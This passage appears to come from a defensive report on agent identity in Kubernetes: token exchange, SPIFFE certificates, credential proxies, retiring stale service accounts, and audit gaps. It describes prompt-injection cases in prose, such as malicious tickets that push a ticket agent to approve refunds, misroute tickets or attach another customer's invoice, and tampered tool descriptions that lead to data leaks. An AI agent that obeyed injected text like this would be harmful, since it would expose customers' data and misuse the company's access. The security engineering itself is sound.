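4. If it finds one, it returns temporary credentials for the role, and the pod uses them to read the bucket.

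The administrator must also remove the permission from the node's role. Otherwise the old access remains alongside the access granted to the new identity.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer federation, though some versions route the request through a program on the node. Podala Narasimha points out that the three providers store the record linking account and role in different places, so the team that controls it can vary by provider. He recommends that the platform team own the record everywhere, so that an agent able to edit objects in its own namespace can't give itself a stronger cloud role.

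Cloud federation mainly helps with the provider's own services. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that gives programs identities in a common format across clusters and clouds. The ticket agent's identity might be `spiffe://cluster.example/ns/support/sa/ticket-agent`, which names its namespace and service account. The agent needs its own service account first, because if it still used the `support` namespace's default account, it would share an identity with every other pod using that account.

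SPIRE, the usual software for issuing SPIFFE identities, runs a helper program on each node. When a pod requests its identity over a local connection, the helper uses information from the node's kernel and the kubelet to identify the pod. If an administrator has registered that kind of pod, the helper gives it a short-lived certificate and a matching private key. The request stays on the node, so the ticket agent's network policy doesn't need a new rule.

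A certificate is harder to misuse than an ordinary token because the caller must also prove that it holds the private key, which it never sends. A thief who found the certificate in a log therefore couldn't use it without the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a standard that adds a similar check to tokens. Neither method stops an attacker who can run commands in the pod and use the private key there.

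Workload identity also can't show whether somebody has manipulated the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to facts such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. These checks could detect replaced software, but a ticket agent manipulated by a malicious ticket would still pass, because the ticket changes neither its code nor its model.

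### Token exchange when the agent acts for a person

So far the agent has acted only under its own identity. Its rights may be wider than those of an employee who gives it a task, and she could use it to read tickets she isn't allowed to see. Giving the agent her password would prevent this, but the agent could then do everything she can do, and the logs would show only her name.

Most online services use the OAuth standard to let one program act for a user without the user's password. OAuth's token exchange extension, RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can name both the person, in the `sub` (subject) field, and the agent, in the `act` (actor) field.

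In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway makes the exchange and the tools allow only actions that both the person and the agent may perform. If *P*(*u*) is the user's set of permissions, *P*(*a*) the agent's, and *S* the set requested for the task, the token should allow *P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*a*) ∩ *S*, which is never larger than the smallest of the three sets.

Suppose Dana, who handles refunds at the example company, asks the ticket agent to sort the 12 tickets in her queue. She makes the request in the ticket system, where she is already logged in. A proxy in front of that system handles the agent's calls:

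1. The agent picks up the job and asks to move the first ticket, proving its identity with a token of its own.
2. The proxy sends both Dana's token and the agent's token to the company's issuer, and asks for permission to read and move tickets in the refunds queue.
3. The issuer checks both tokens, works out which of the requested permissions both hold, and returns a new token that lasts five minutes.
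4. The proxy forwards the agent's request with the new token. The ticket system checks the token, moves the ticket and logs both names.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "ticket-api",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {"sub": "spiffe://cluster.example/ns/support/sa/ticket-agent"},
  "scope": "refunds-queue:read refunds-queue:move",
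  "iat": 1793869200,
  "exp": 1793869500
}
```

| Action | Dana | Ticket agent | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and move tickets in the refunds queue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read tickets in the legal queue | No | Yes | No |
| Approve a refund | Yes | No | No |

If one of the 12 tickets contains an instruction to approve a refund and the agent tries to follow it, the ticket system blocks the attempt because the agent doesn't have that right. But the agent could still follow an instruction to move the other 11 tickets to the wrong queue, because its task requires the right to move them.

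RFC 8693 defines how to ask for a token and how to name the parties, but leaves the choice of permissions to the issuer. A poorly configured issuer could return a token with all of Dana's rights and still comply with the standard, so the company has to test the issuer's rule for choosing permissions as well as check that its software supports the exchange.

The exchange also needs a person who has logged in. Most of the ticket agent's work starts with a customer's message, and an email proves little about who sent it. For customers who log in to a portal to write, the company could name the customer in the token. A malicious ticket could then affect only that customer's own tickets, so it could not make the agent close other people's tickets, as in the attack in the first section. The agent would still need its own identity to search past tickets, because no customer is allowed to read those.

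Delegated permissions are harder to limit when one agent passes work to another. In the invoice example from the first section, the first agent left out the user's read-only restriction and the second made a payment. A read-only token would have preserved the restriction, provided the second agent had to use it instead of its own wider rights. NIST lists Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification, as one attempt to reliably narrow permissions along such a chain.

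### Letting a proxy add the credential

Many outside services accept only a fixed key, but a proxy can hold that key and add it to each request, so the agent never has it. The ticket agent already reaches its model this way if the gateway holds the provider's key. Podala Narasimha notes that an agent can't leak a secret it has never seen, whatever the network allows. If the agents in the METR case had used such a proxy on a separate machine, they would have had no key to reveal.

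The proxy makes the key safer only if it meets three conditions. It must check who is calling, since otherwise every pod that can connect to it can use the key. It must send the key only to the service that issued it, because callers who can choose the destination could have the key sent to an unauthorized server. It must remove the key from anything it returns, including error messages that repeat the original request.

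An attacker who controls the agent can still make requests through the proxy. At METR, the attacker could have kept using the model through a proxy for as long as the compromised machine had access. But a proxy can limit the damage by enforcing a budget, which the key itself didn't have. With a cap of $200 a day, three weeks of misuse would have cost at most $4,200. The proxy would also have refused requests over the cap, and someone might have investigated those refusals.

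The proxy can also hold risky requests for a person to approve. In Podala Narasimha's design, each approval covers one call with its exact inputs and then expires, so the agent can't use it for a different action. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading them, so a company should require approval only for actions that matter.

A proxy that holds keys is an attractive target, so the example company could run a separate proxy for each outside service. Breaking into one proxy then wouldn't expose the keys held by the others.

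### Agyn and Kagenti

Two recent platforms for running agents on Kubernetes combine these methods differently. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe an open-source platform that their company develops. Each conversation gets its own pod, with the agent and its tools in separate containers. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool's, and never to the agent's. If a malicious instruction led the model to print its environment variables, the output would therefore contain no keys.

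Agyn also creates a certificate for each agent when its pod starts and deletes that network identity when the pod stops. By default, the pod stops after five minutes without activity. The certificate identifies the agent to other services, and rules limit which services the agent may contact. However, the agent's storage persists between sessions, so if a tool returned a password and the agent saved it in a file, the password will still be there in the next session.

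Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. This claim goes further than their evidence. The paper reports no attack tests, and its comparison with four other platforms is a feature table in which only Agyn has every feature. Separate containers also don't prevent an agent from misusing a tool through its normal functions. Benkovich and Valkov acknowledge that Agyn lacks a hard spending cap, one of the controls missing in the theft from METR.

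Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes an engineer's two-week trial of Kagenti, a Red Hat project unrelated to kagent. Kagenti adds two helper containers to each agent's pod. One fetches and renews a SPIFFE certificate. The other registers the agent with Keycloak, an identity server, so that the agent can exchange tokens for short-lived ones with limited permissions. These replace stored keys for services that accept such tokens, but the agent's pod still holds working credentials for short periods.

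The trial included a small test of the network rules. A pod in an unauthorised namespace tried to call an agent, and the proxy on the node reset the connection before any request got through. Agents in the same namespace could all call each other. The engineer also found that the proxy ignored rules about types of request, such as allowing reads but not deletions, because these need an additional proxy.

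| | Agyn | Kagenti |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity | New certificate for each pod, deleted when the pod stops | SPIFFE certificate, renewed while the pod runs |
| Credentials for other services | Kept in the tool's container | Exchanged for short-lived tokens |
| What a manipulated agent can still do | Use any tool in its pod | Use its current tokens and call other agents in its namespace |
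| Reported gaps | No hard spending cap, and incomplete access rules | Rules on types of request need another proxy |

Kagenti also lost records of what agents had done. The agents sent the records to the wrong port, and after the engineer corrected the port, a filter discarded some of them. Neither fault produced an error. Missing records matter with short-lived credentials because the credential soon disappears, and then only the log can show who used it.

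Red Hat calls Kagenti ready for production with single agents, which seems overstated because the software was still in alpha. The article also describes Kubernetes tokens as long-lived by default, which isn't true of the newer kind.

The example company can combine these designs. The ticket system can accept exchanged tokens, the search index can check the agent's certificate, and the gateway can hold the model provider's key if the provider accepts nothing better. For an agent that reads text from strangers, keeping outside keys out of its container is more urgent than shortening their lifetimes, because it also protects keys that can't be made short-lived.

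### What expiry does not solve

Automatic renewal keeps access working for as long as the identity behind it exists. An account with one-hour tokens can keep getting new ones all year, even if its project ended in January. Each token is new, so a search for old credentials won't find the problem. To end the access, the company has to delete the identity or its permissions, which the next section covers.

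Waiting for an agent's token to expire is not enough to stop it in an emergency. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed procedure that withdraws the agent's identities and cloud links, shuts down its pods, blocks their network traffic and ends their sessions at the gateway. Some services will still accept tokens issued before the shutdown until those tokens expire.

Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can make valid tokens and choose the names and expiry dates in them. In the July 2026 case, agents used a stolen signing key six days after the theft. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that such attacks are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. He advised companies to keep signing keys out of unsecured storage and to destroy old keys after replacing them.

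Replacing the signing key on a schedule limits how long a stolen key works, just as a short lifetime does for a stolen token. If the company replaces the key every 90 days, one stolen at a random moment works for 45 days on average, provided that services stop accepting the old key. Not all software makes this easy. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared Keycloak with NIST's draft advice in January and noted that automatic replacement of signing keys was still a requested feature.

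Some older systems accept only passwords. The company can put a proxy in front of such a system and change the password often. With a daily change, a stolen password would work for 12 hours on average. Only the proxy should have the password, because each change would break any other program that uses it. People can also weaken this protection by giving an agent a password in conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool request more information from the user, and NIST notes the protocol's warning against using this feature to collect sensitive information.

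Shortening token lifetimes makes pods depend more on the issuer. If pods replace their one-hour tokens after 48 minutes, they will start to lose access once an issuer outage exceeds 12 minutes. With five-minute tokens replaced after four minutes, a stolen copy works for an average of three minutes instead of 36, but pods will start to lose access after an outage of only one minute. An hour is a reasonable starting point for the ticket agent's own identity token. The exchanged tokens can have shorter lifetimes, because failing to get one delays a single job but doesn't stop the agent.

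### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Most of the methods in this section use finished standards, including OAuth, token exchange and DPoP. Those still in development mainly cover agents that cross company boundaries or pass tasks to one another. In August, NIST still described several of these specifications as emerging. They include Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF effort to let programs identify themselves across different systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which helps a program use a company login to access another service.

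In February 2026, NIST began its own project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) responded to a separate NIST request for information on AI agent security, saying that current practice frequently violates basic security principles. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply to people's logins as well as programs.

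On October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as a separate identity that a company can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles.

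Security specialists disagree about how much new work agents require. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that traditional identity systems fail because they assume long-lived human accounts. NIST emphasizes established standards more and says companies can already issue narrow, short-lived credentials. For an agent inside one company, such as the ticket agent, NIST's position seems right, since every step in Dana's request uses an existing standard. The coalition's concern is more relevant when agents from several companies work together, because each company then has to trust identities and permissions that another issued.

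NIST plans to test its principles in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. The principles are not a technical standard, so a product that claims to follow them may still give an agent a permanent key. A buyer can check this by asking where each credential is stored, when it expires and how to revoke it before then.

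## Retiring service accounts that no longer have a purpose

A stale service account is one that can still log in after its purpose has ended. Short-lived tokens don't solve the problem, because Kubernetes keeps issuing new ones as long as the account exists. An agent that gets hold of such an account gains whatever rights the old job needed.

### Why stale accounts survive

When an employee leaves, her removal from the payroll normally prompts someone to close her account, but nothing similar happens when a program falls out of use. According to the Kubernetes documentation, companies often copy people's accounts from a staff database and follow a formal process to create new ones, whereas users can quickly create a service account for a specific task. This ease helps security at first, because each program can have its own account with narrow rights. But a company with no formal process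 for creating these accounts usually has none for removing them either.

The only person who knew what an account was for may have been the engineer who created it, and that engineer may have moved to another team. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found persistent gaps in the ownership of non-human identities (service accounts, API keys and other identities that belong to programs).

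Some programs share a service account. If three programs use the same account and the only program that reads Secrets shuts down, the other two still need the account, and it usually keeps its permission to read Secrets. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes advice on non-human identities, calls shared accounts a design flaw because they make reviews imprecise and break-ins harder to contain.

Deleting an account may also break something that nobody knew depended on it. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, which covers a SANS Institute survey, gives fear of downtime as a common reason for leaving machine credentials unchanged for months or years. An engineer may never hear about a stale account left in place, but will hear the same day if deleting it stops the monthly invoices.

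### What the leak scans and surveys measured

In autumn 2025, GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searched public code on GitHub and public container images on Docker Hub for Kubernetes credentials, then tested the ones it found. The working credentials gave access to 44 clusters, including one with more than 200 nodes. Thirteen of the clusters (about 30%) had been exposed for more than two years, and the oldest working leak dated from 2021. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) repeated the main figures in October 2026, so they can look a year newer than they are.

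These 44 clusters aren't a count of stale accounts, because some of the credentials were certificates that people use to log in, and some of the accounts may still have had a purpose. GitGuardian also doesn't say how many clusters' credentials its scan could have found, so the scan gives no rate. It does show that owners can leave a working credential in public view for years. Almost all the working service-account tokens were in Docker Hub images, probably because automated builds had copied them there. One token opened a cluster whose Secrets held passwords to private images and private code.

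SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that only 8% of organisations replace more than 75% of their non-human credentials every 90 days. The survey covered over 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and SANS reports that 85% of respondents were in the United States. SANS overstates the result when it says the other 92% fail to replace the majority of their credentials in that time, because an organisation that replaces 60% of them would also fall into this group.

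In the *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, Greene (2026) reports that 59% of organisations replace fewer than half, and another 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, about 26% replace at least half, including 18% that replace between half and three quarters. Greene says sponsors helped pay for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

*The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, is a larger survey of 5,000 IT and security managers in 17 countries, carried out by the research firm Vanson Bourne in early 2026. Sophos says that only 34% of organisations rotate or audit their service accounts and other non-human identities at least once a week. Another 37.7% do so quarterly, so about 72% do it at least once a quarter.

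The two surveys seem to disagree because their questions differed. In Sophos' survey, a manager who reads through a list of accounts every three months can count that as an audit, even if nobody replaces any credentials.

Sophos also says weak management of non-human identities contributed to 41% of identity breaches. This figure comes from the 510 organisations that failed to stop their most serious attack, each of which could choose more than one cause. The category combines orphaned service accounts with keys stored in code and passwords that never change, so the share of breaches that involved a stale account could be from almost zero to 41%.

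Surveys like these are reasonable evidence of what managers say about their own organisations, but they can't show how many accounts are stale, because a manager who has lost track of an account can't report it. Token rotation is also a poor measure of staleness, because an account whose project ended two years ago is still stale even if a program replaces its token every week. A company will learn more by counting the accounts on its own cluster.

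### How to retire an account

The team should order the steps so that it can undo them until it is confident that nothing needs the account.

1. List every service account, together with the pods, scheduled jobs and stopped deployments that name it. A monthly job has no running pod for most of the month, so a list of running pods would make its account look unused.
2. Find an owner. If the inventory record doesn't name one, the team can look at who last changed the account's roles. If nobody claims the account, the team responsible for its namespace should decide.
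3. Establish when the account last logged in, and from where.
4. Disable the account in a way that the team can reverse.
5. Wait, and watch for requests that now fail.
6. Delete the account.
7. Remove what remains elsewhere, such as role bindings, links to cloud roles and keys at outside services.

The third step requires the API server's audit log and the logs of any service that checks token signatures itself, because the audit log records only requests to the API server. A cloud provider's token service does its own checking, and other services may too. The last-use date on an older-style token's Secret covers only the time since the cluster began tracking it, so a missing date doesn't prove that nobody ever used the token.

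Kubernetes has no switch for disabling a service account. The closest substitute is to save copies of the account's role bindings and cloud links, then remove the originals. If a binding also covers other accounts, the team removes only this account from it. The account can still log in, but it has only the permissions that every account has, and the team can restore its other rights within minutes. Deleting a permanent token would be harder to reverse, because the team would usually have to give a new one to every program that used it. If a tool keeps the cluster in line with an approved configuration, as in InfoQ's system, the team has to make the change in that configuration, or the tool will restore the bindings.

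A refused request during the wait before deletion shows that something still uses the account. The team should identify the caller before restoring any rights, because it may be an attacker with a copied token. If the team already suspects a leak, it should delete the account immediately, even if that breaks something.

When the team deletes an account, Kubernetes also deletes the Secrets that hold its tokens, and the API server then rejects every copy of those tokens. This doesn't affect other passwords that the old program used. For example, a cluster often stores passwords for container registries, the sites from which it downloads images. GitGuardian found 2,034 leaked credentials with a usable registry address, and 46% of them still worked. It reports that such credentials regularly remain valid after their clusters are gone, and recommends revoking them when a cluster shuts down. The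 GitHub tokens in the sample also gave access to 730 private code repositories.

### The example company's 300 accounts

Running pods use 180 of the example company's 300 accounts. Of the other 120, 30 logged in during the past 90 days and 90 did not. Twelve of those 90 hold tokens that never expire, and five of the twelve have rights across the whole cluster. (This leaves aside the monitoring tool's binding, which lets all 300 accounts read pod descriptions.)

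| Accounts | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unused for 90 days, with a permanent token and cluster-wide rights | 5 | Disable now |
| Unused for 90 days, with a permanent token and narrower rights | 7 | Disable next |
| Unused for 90 days, without a permanent token | 78 | Find owners, then disable in batches |
| No running pod, but a recent login | 30 | Find out what is logging in |
| In use by a running pod | 180 | Check that the pod still has a purpose |

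The company should retire the five accounts first because anyone who finds a copy of one of their tokens can use it in all 25 namespaces at any time. It should disable them even if it can't find their owners. One of them might serve a yearly job, but the company can quickly restore that account's rights, and the job's failure will reveal who owns it.

The 78 accounts without permanent tokens are less urgent to retire because they have none for an attacker to steal. But every deployment account that can create pods in their namespaces effectively has their unused rights too.

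A recent login doesn't prove that an account has a legitimate purpose. One of the 30 is the deployment account from the earlier example, whose permanent token somebody copied into `ticket-settings`. It logged in yesterday, and nobody owns it. For each of the 30, the company should check whether the address and program in the audit log fit the account's purpose. The login may have come from a script on a former employee's machine or from someone who stole the credentials.

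The company can't permanently delete the default accounts of its 25 namespaces. For these, it can only remove the rights people have added and make sure no permanent tokens remain.

### Why 90 days is too short

Suppose a program logs in once every *T* days, and the company reviews the last *W* days of logs. If the review is on a random date, the chance that the logs include a login is *W*/*T*, or 1 if *W* is at least *T*. With a 90-day window, the chance is 90/365, or about 25%, for a yearly job and about 49% for a half-yearly job. A monthly job always appears.

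If eight of the company's service accounts are used for yearly jobs, a 90-day review will on average find recent logins for two of them and class the other six as unused. That 25% is an average over the whole year. A job that closes the company's books each January will always show up in a February review and never in an October one.

The company could keep its logs for 13 months, so that a yearly job still shows up if it runs a little late. Full audit logs are large, but a summary with one line per account for each day it logs in is enough, which is at most 109,500 lines a year for 300 accounts. If the company has only 90 days of logs now, it can repeat the review every 90 days and delete an account only after four reviews in a row find no login. Four reviews cover only 360 days, so the company should also ask owners about yearly jobs before it deletes anything.

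Waiting a year to delete an account does little harm once it has no rights. The 90-day window is therefore good enough for deciding which accounts to disable, but not which to delete.

### New accounts with old names

If the company deletes an account but leaves its role bindings, a new account with the same name can inherit the old rights. According to the Kubernetes 1.36 reference, a binding identifies an account only by its kind, name and namespace. It has no field for the unique identifier that Kubernetes gives every object. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that people's accounts have the same problem, since someone who creates a user with a deleted user's name inherits that user's rights.

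Suppose the company retires an account called `report-builder` in the `finance` namespace but forgets to delete a binding that lets it read every Secret in the cluster. A year later, the finance team deploys an agent that formats monthly reports and creates an account for it with the same name in the same namespace. Because the binding identifies the account by name, the agent can immediately read the Secrets of all 25 namespaces, even though the finance team has granted it no permissions. Copies of the old account's tokens still won't work, because a token contains the account's unique identifier as well as its name.

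Deleting a namespace removes the bindings inside it, but cluster-wide bindings and bindings in other namespaces that refer to its service accounts remain. If somebody later creates a namespace with the same name, Kubernetes automatically adds a default service account, which immediately gains any permissions still bound to the old default account.

Red Hat points out that a binding can refer to a role that doesn't exist. If someone later creates a role with that name for another purpose, the accounts in the forgotten binding gain its permissions. Red Hat says it is typically safe to remove roles granted only to accounts that no longer exist, and that doing so makes the active roles easier to review.

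To find these leftovers, the team can compare every binding with the accounts and roles that exist, and remove the entries that match nothing. It should do this after each deletion and before anyone creates an account with an old name. Cloud roles need the same check because the subject field in a Kubernetes token identifies an account only by its namespace and name. A cloud policy that matches this field will also accept a new account with the same namespace and name.

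### What the automatic clean-up leaves behind

Kubernetes' automatic clean-up of older-style tokens, which has been stable since version 1.30, addresses only part of the problem of stale accounts.

Once a day, the clean-up looks for older-style tokens that Kubernetes created automatically, that are stored in Secrets no pod currently mounts, and that nobody has used for a year. It marks these tokens as invalid, and the API server then refuses them. If a program still needs a token, someone can reactivate it by removing a label from its Secret. Otherwise, Kubernetes deletes the token after a second year without use.

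For a token with no recorded use, the first year starts on the date the cluster began tracking token use. If the example company's cluster began tracking on March 1, 2026, the clean-up won't invalidate a token last used in 2022 until March 2027 and won't delete it until March 2028.

The clean-up treats a token as automatically created if the account's `secrets` field lists its Secret. Tokens that people created by hand normally aren't listed there, so the clean-up skips them unless somebody has added them to the field. Suppose Kubernetes created 8 of the company's 12 unused permanent tokens, and engineers created the other 4 without listing them. The clean-up will eventually delete the 8 if no pod mounts them, but the 4 will work until someone deletes them. The team can check the `secrets` field to see which tokens it has to delete by hand. The clean-up doesn't remove the service accounts,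 their role bindings or their cloud roles.

An administrator who runs the control plane can shorten the period with the `--legacy-service-account-token-clean-up-period` setting. A period of 90 days would remove unused tokens sooner but would also invalidate the tokens of most yearly jobs. Whatever the period, the team should set an alert for attempts to use invalidated tokens. Kubernetes records these attempts in the audit log and counts them in the `invalid_legacy_auto_token_uses_total` metric. An attempt usually comes from a forgotten program, but it could also be the first sign that someone has stolen the token.

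### Making removal the default for agents

Companies that deploy many agents accumulate accounts faster. In the SANS survey, 76% of organisations reported growth in non-human identities, and 73% were deploying agents or other automations that need credentials. No single control over them, such as approvals or audit trails, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. Sophos adds that agents can start other agents, each with its own credentials.

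Suppose the example company deploys ten agents a month, each with its own account, and uses each agent for six months, so that about 60 are in use at any time. If nobody removes accounts, the company will have 240 after two years, 180 of them stale. If it deletes each account when it retires the agent, the total stays at about 60.

The simplest way to remove a service account along with its agent is to put the agent's deployment, service account, roles and bindings in one package, so that uninstalling the agent removes them all. Giving each agent its own namespace also works, but deleting the namespace leaves any bindings outside it. Agyn, the agent platform described in the previous section, goes further and deletes an agent's network identity whenever its pod stops. In each case, the removal procedure has to include cloud roles and keys for outside services, because deleting Kubernetes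 objects doesn't normally affect them. Engineers should also add any later permissions to the package, because uninstalling it won't remove a binding that someone created by hand during an outage.

Deletion with the deployment doesn't help if everyone forgets the agent and leaves it running. For this reason, every agent's account should have an owner and an end date from the start. The ticket agent's might look like this:

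```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: ticket-agent
  namespace: support
  annotations:
    company.example/owner: support-team
    company.example/purpose: sort incoming support tickets
    company.example/end-date: "2027-06-01"
```

Kubernetes stores these annotations but does nothing with them, so the company needs a small scheduled program to act on them. It could warn the owner two weeks before the end date, remove the account's bindings on that date and delete the account some weeks later. It should also stop the agent, which might otherwise look for another way to do its work when its requests fail. A weekday morning is a better time for this than a weekend night, in case the owner missed the warning and still needs the account.

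The company can have the API server reject new service accounts that lack an owner or an end date. The rule has to exempt default accounts, because Kubernetes creates those without annotations. If the rule blocked them, pods that don't name an account couldn't start in new namespaces.

Owners may start renewing every account out of habit. Asking them to state the agent's current task helps a little, and the program can show the date of last use beside the request. An owner who sees that an agent last logged in seven months ago has a reason to let the account expire. If the owning team no longer exists, nobody renews the account and it loses its access rights.

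The clean-up program needs rights in every namespace to read accounts, stop agents, and delete bindings and accounts, but not to create any of these. If it has only those rights, someone who stole its token could do serious harm by stopping the company's programs, but couldn't use the token to grant new permissions.

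## Why audits miss inherited access, and how to test for it

The ticket agent could have passed an audit before the example company changed anything. Its service account had few roles, its traffic log listed only the four services it needed, and the support team could have explained each one. But the agent could connect to 200 services. Auditors usually work from logs, settings and owners' answers, and inherited access often doesn't show up in any of them.

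### What logs, settings and access reviews leave out

Logs record only the access an agent has used. Ninety days of traffic logs wouldn't have listed the 196 services that the ticket agent had never tried to reach. Activity logs also miss identities that weren't used during the period they cover. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, cites a finding by the security company Entro that 62% of non-human identities in Amazon cloud environments had been inactive for 90 days but still had full access.

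Some clusters don't log the access that agents use. Kubernetes' audit logging is off until an administrator sets it up, according to the *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) from the US security agencies NSA and CISA. The guide recommends logging requests for Secrets without their contents, which keeps passwords out of the log. But the log then shows an auditor only that the ticket agent read `ticket-settings`, not that this Secret held a deployment account's token.

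Settings can mislead an auditor too. A company that must prove it restricts traffic will usually hand over its network policies, but Kubernetes lists these even if the network plugin ignores them. A policy that the plugin supports can also leave gaps, as Bufalino and colleagues found in some packaged applications.

Shared accounts make it hard to tell who did what. Many OpenAI workloads shared one credential for the package mirror, so nobody could tell from the credential which workload had made a request. The example company would have the same problem if its ticket agent and a reporting script both used the `support` namespace's default account. Newer Kubernetes tokens also name the pod, but this helps only if the log keeps the pod's name and someone can still find out what the pod was running.

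An agent's pod has often gone by the time an auditor looks for it. NSA and CISA warn that Kubernetes' built-in logging doesn't preserve the logs of a container, pod or node that dies, and that log-analysis tools typically match events by network address, which works badly when pods keep moving. Suppose a diagnostic agent like InfoQ's handles 20 investigations a day, each in a new pod that runs for 10 minutes. If the investigations never overlap, a pod exists for 200 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so an auditor who lists the running pods at a random moment has about a 14% chance of seeing one.

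Companies designed access reviews for employees. A few times a year, a manager goes through a list of staff and confirms or removes each person's permissions. NSA and CISA recommend reviewing roles periodically and whenever system administrators change. But an agent's access can grow without any change in staff, for instance when another team moves its data into a store that the agent can read. A support manager who is asked whether the ticket agent still sorts tickets will say yes and renew all of its access.

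In a January 2026 survey of 383 security leaders by the Cloud Security Alliance and Oasis Security, 78% said they had no formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis sells software for managing such identities, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

A review can also be out of date within a week. O'Reilly describes Microsoft research from June 2026 on the descriptions that agents read when they choose tools through MCP. An attacker who changes a description can steer an agent into leaking data, and in default configurations nobody has to approve the change. Access can also grow through wildcard permissions, which Yakim reports developers frequently give to Kubernetes operators. A wildcard that covers every kind of object also covers kinds added after the review.

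### Four reviews that pass

An agent's access may depend on settings in the network, the cluster, the cloud account and an application, and a different specialist usually reviews each. Suppose the example company has made all the repairs described so far, and four people now review the ticket agent.

The ticket system keeps attachments in a cloud storage bucket. It can attach any stored file to a ticket if the caller gives the file's name. The billing team keeps its invoices in another folder of the same bucket, because one team used to run both systems.

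| Review | Finding | Why it passes | Link it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The agent can connect to four services, including the ticket system | It needs all four | From the agent to the ticket system |
| Application | The agent's login can edit tickets, which includes attaching stored files | Every caller must log in, and the agent has to edit tickets to sort them | From the agent's request to a file lookup by the ticket system's pod |
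| Cluster | The ticket system's pod has its own service account | The account has no Kubernetes roles | From the pod to its service account |
| Cloud | That account has a cloud role for one bucket | The ticket system stores its attachments there | From the account to every file in the bucket |

Someone could write a ticket that tells the agent to attach another customer's invoice. If the agent obeys, the ticket system acts as a confused deputy: it reads the invoice under its own cloud role and attaches it, and the person who wrote the ticket can open it.

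Formally, let *A*₁ to *A*₄ be the sets of links that the four reviewers see, and let *C*(*A*) be everything the agent can get by following the links in *A*. Each reviewer works out one *C*(*A*ᵢ). The union of the four results contains little more than the agent and its four services, because the other links in the table start further along the path. But *C*(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ *A*₃ ∪ *A*₄) also contains the invoices.

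The easiest fix is to limit the cloud role to the folder that holds the ticket attachments. The ticket system could also refuse to attach a file that belongs to a different customer.

To find such paths, the reviewers should pass on the links they found as well as their verdicts, and one person should join the links together. Working backwards from the most sensitive data is often quicker. For the invoices, that person would ask which identities can read them, which programs use those identities, and who can send requests to those programs. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the July case, where agents combined flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

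### What the standard checklists ask for

NIST's SP 800-190, the *Application container security guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), is the oldest of the main checklists. According to NIST, its countermeasures cover six components: hardware, the host operating system, the container runtime, images, registries and the orchestrator (here, Kubernetes). This division suits a company where each team runs one component, but the path to the invoices also depends on an application's functions and a cloud role, which are not among the six.

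The NSA and CISA guide is closer to the work described here. It recommends refusing all traffic by default, blocking pods from the metadata service, switching off automatic tokens that a program doesn't need, and removing unused components. It also calls for periodic vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which authorized specialists try to break in.

The guide's checklist for network policies doesn't include a connection test. The agencies suggest auditing traffic logs to confirm that limits on connections work. A log can confirm this only if something has tried to make a forbidden connection. The checklist also has no item for requests that a permitted service makes on behalf of its callers, such as downloads by a package mirror.

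Parts of the guide are out of date. It describes Kubernetes creating a Secret with a token for each service account, which Kubernetes stopped doing in version 1.24. The guide's August 2022 version was still the latest in November 2023, according to an update to a blog post by Kubernetes (2021).

NSA and CISA also tell administrators to follow the Kubernetes benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The CIS Benchmark is mostly a list of settings to inspect, which makes it easy to automate and repeat. For example, auditors check whether the network plugin supports policies and whether every namespace has one. A namespace could pass the second check with a single policy that doesn't select the agent.

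In December 2025, the security community OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications. The item closest to inherited access is Identity and Privilege Abuse, which the security company Aikido summarises as privileges that agents inherit from users or systems and then reuse, extend or pass on unintentionally. The remedies include short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task and a separate identity for each agent. OWASP describes the list as a starting point, so a team still has to decide how to prove that an agent's permissions match its task.

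OWASP's separate Top 10 for non-human identities, also from 2025, covers leftover credentials more directly. Its first entry is the failure to remove unneeded identities, and other entries include excessive rights, long-lived secrets and the use of one identity by several programs. But because the list focuses on identities, it is little help with a log store that accepts requests without a login.

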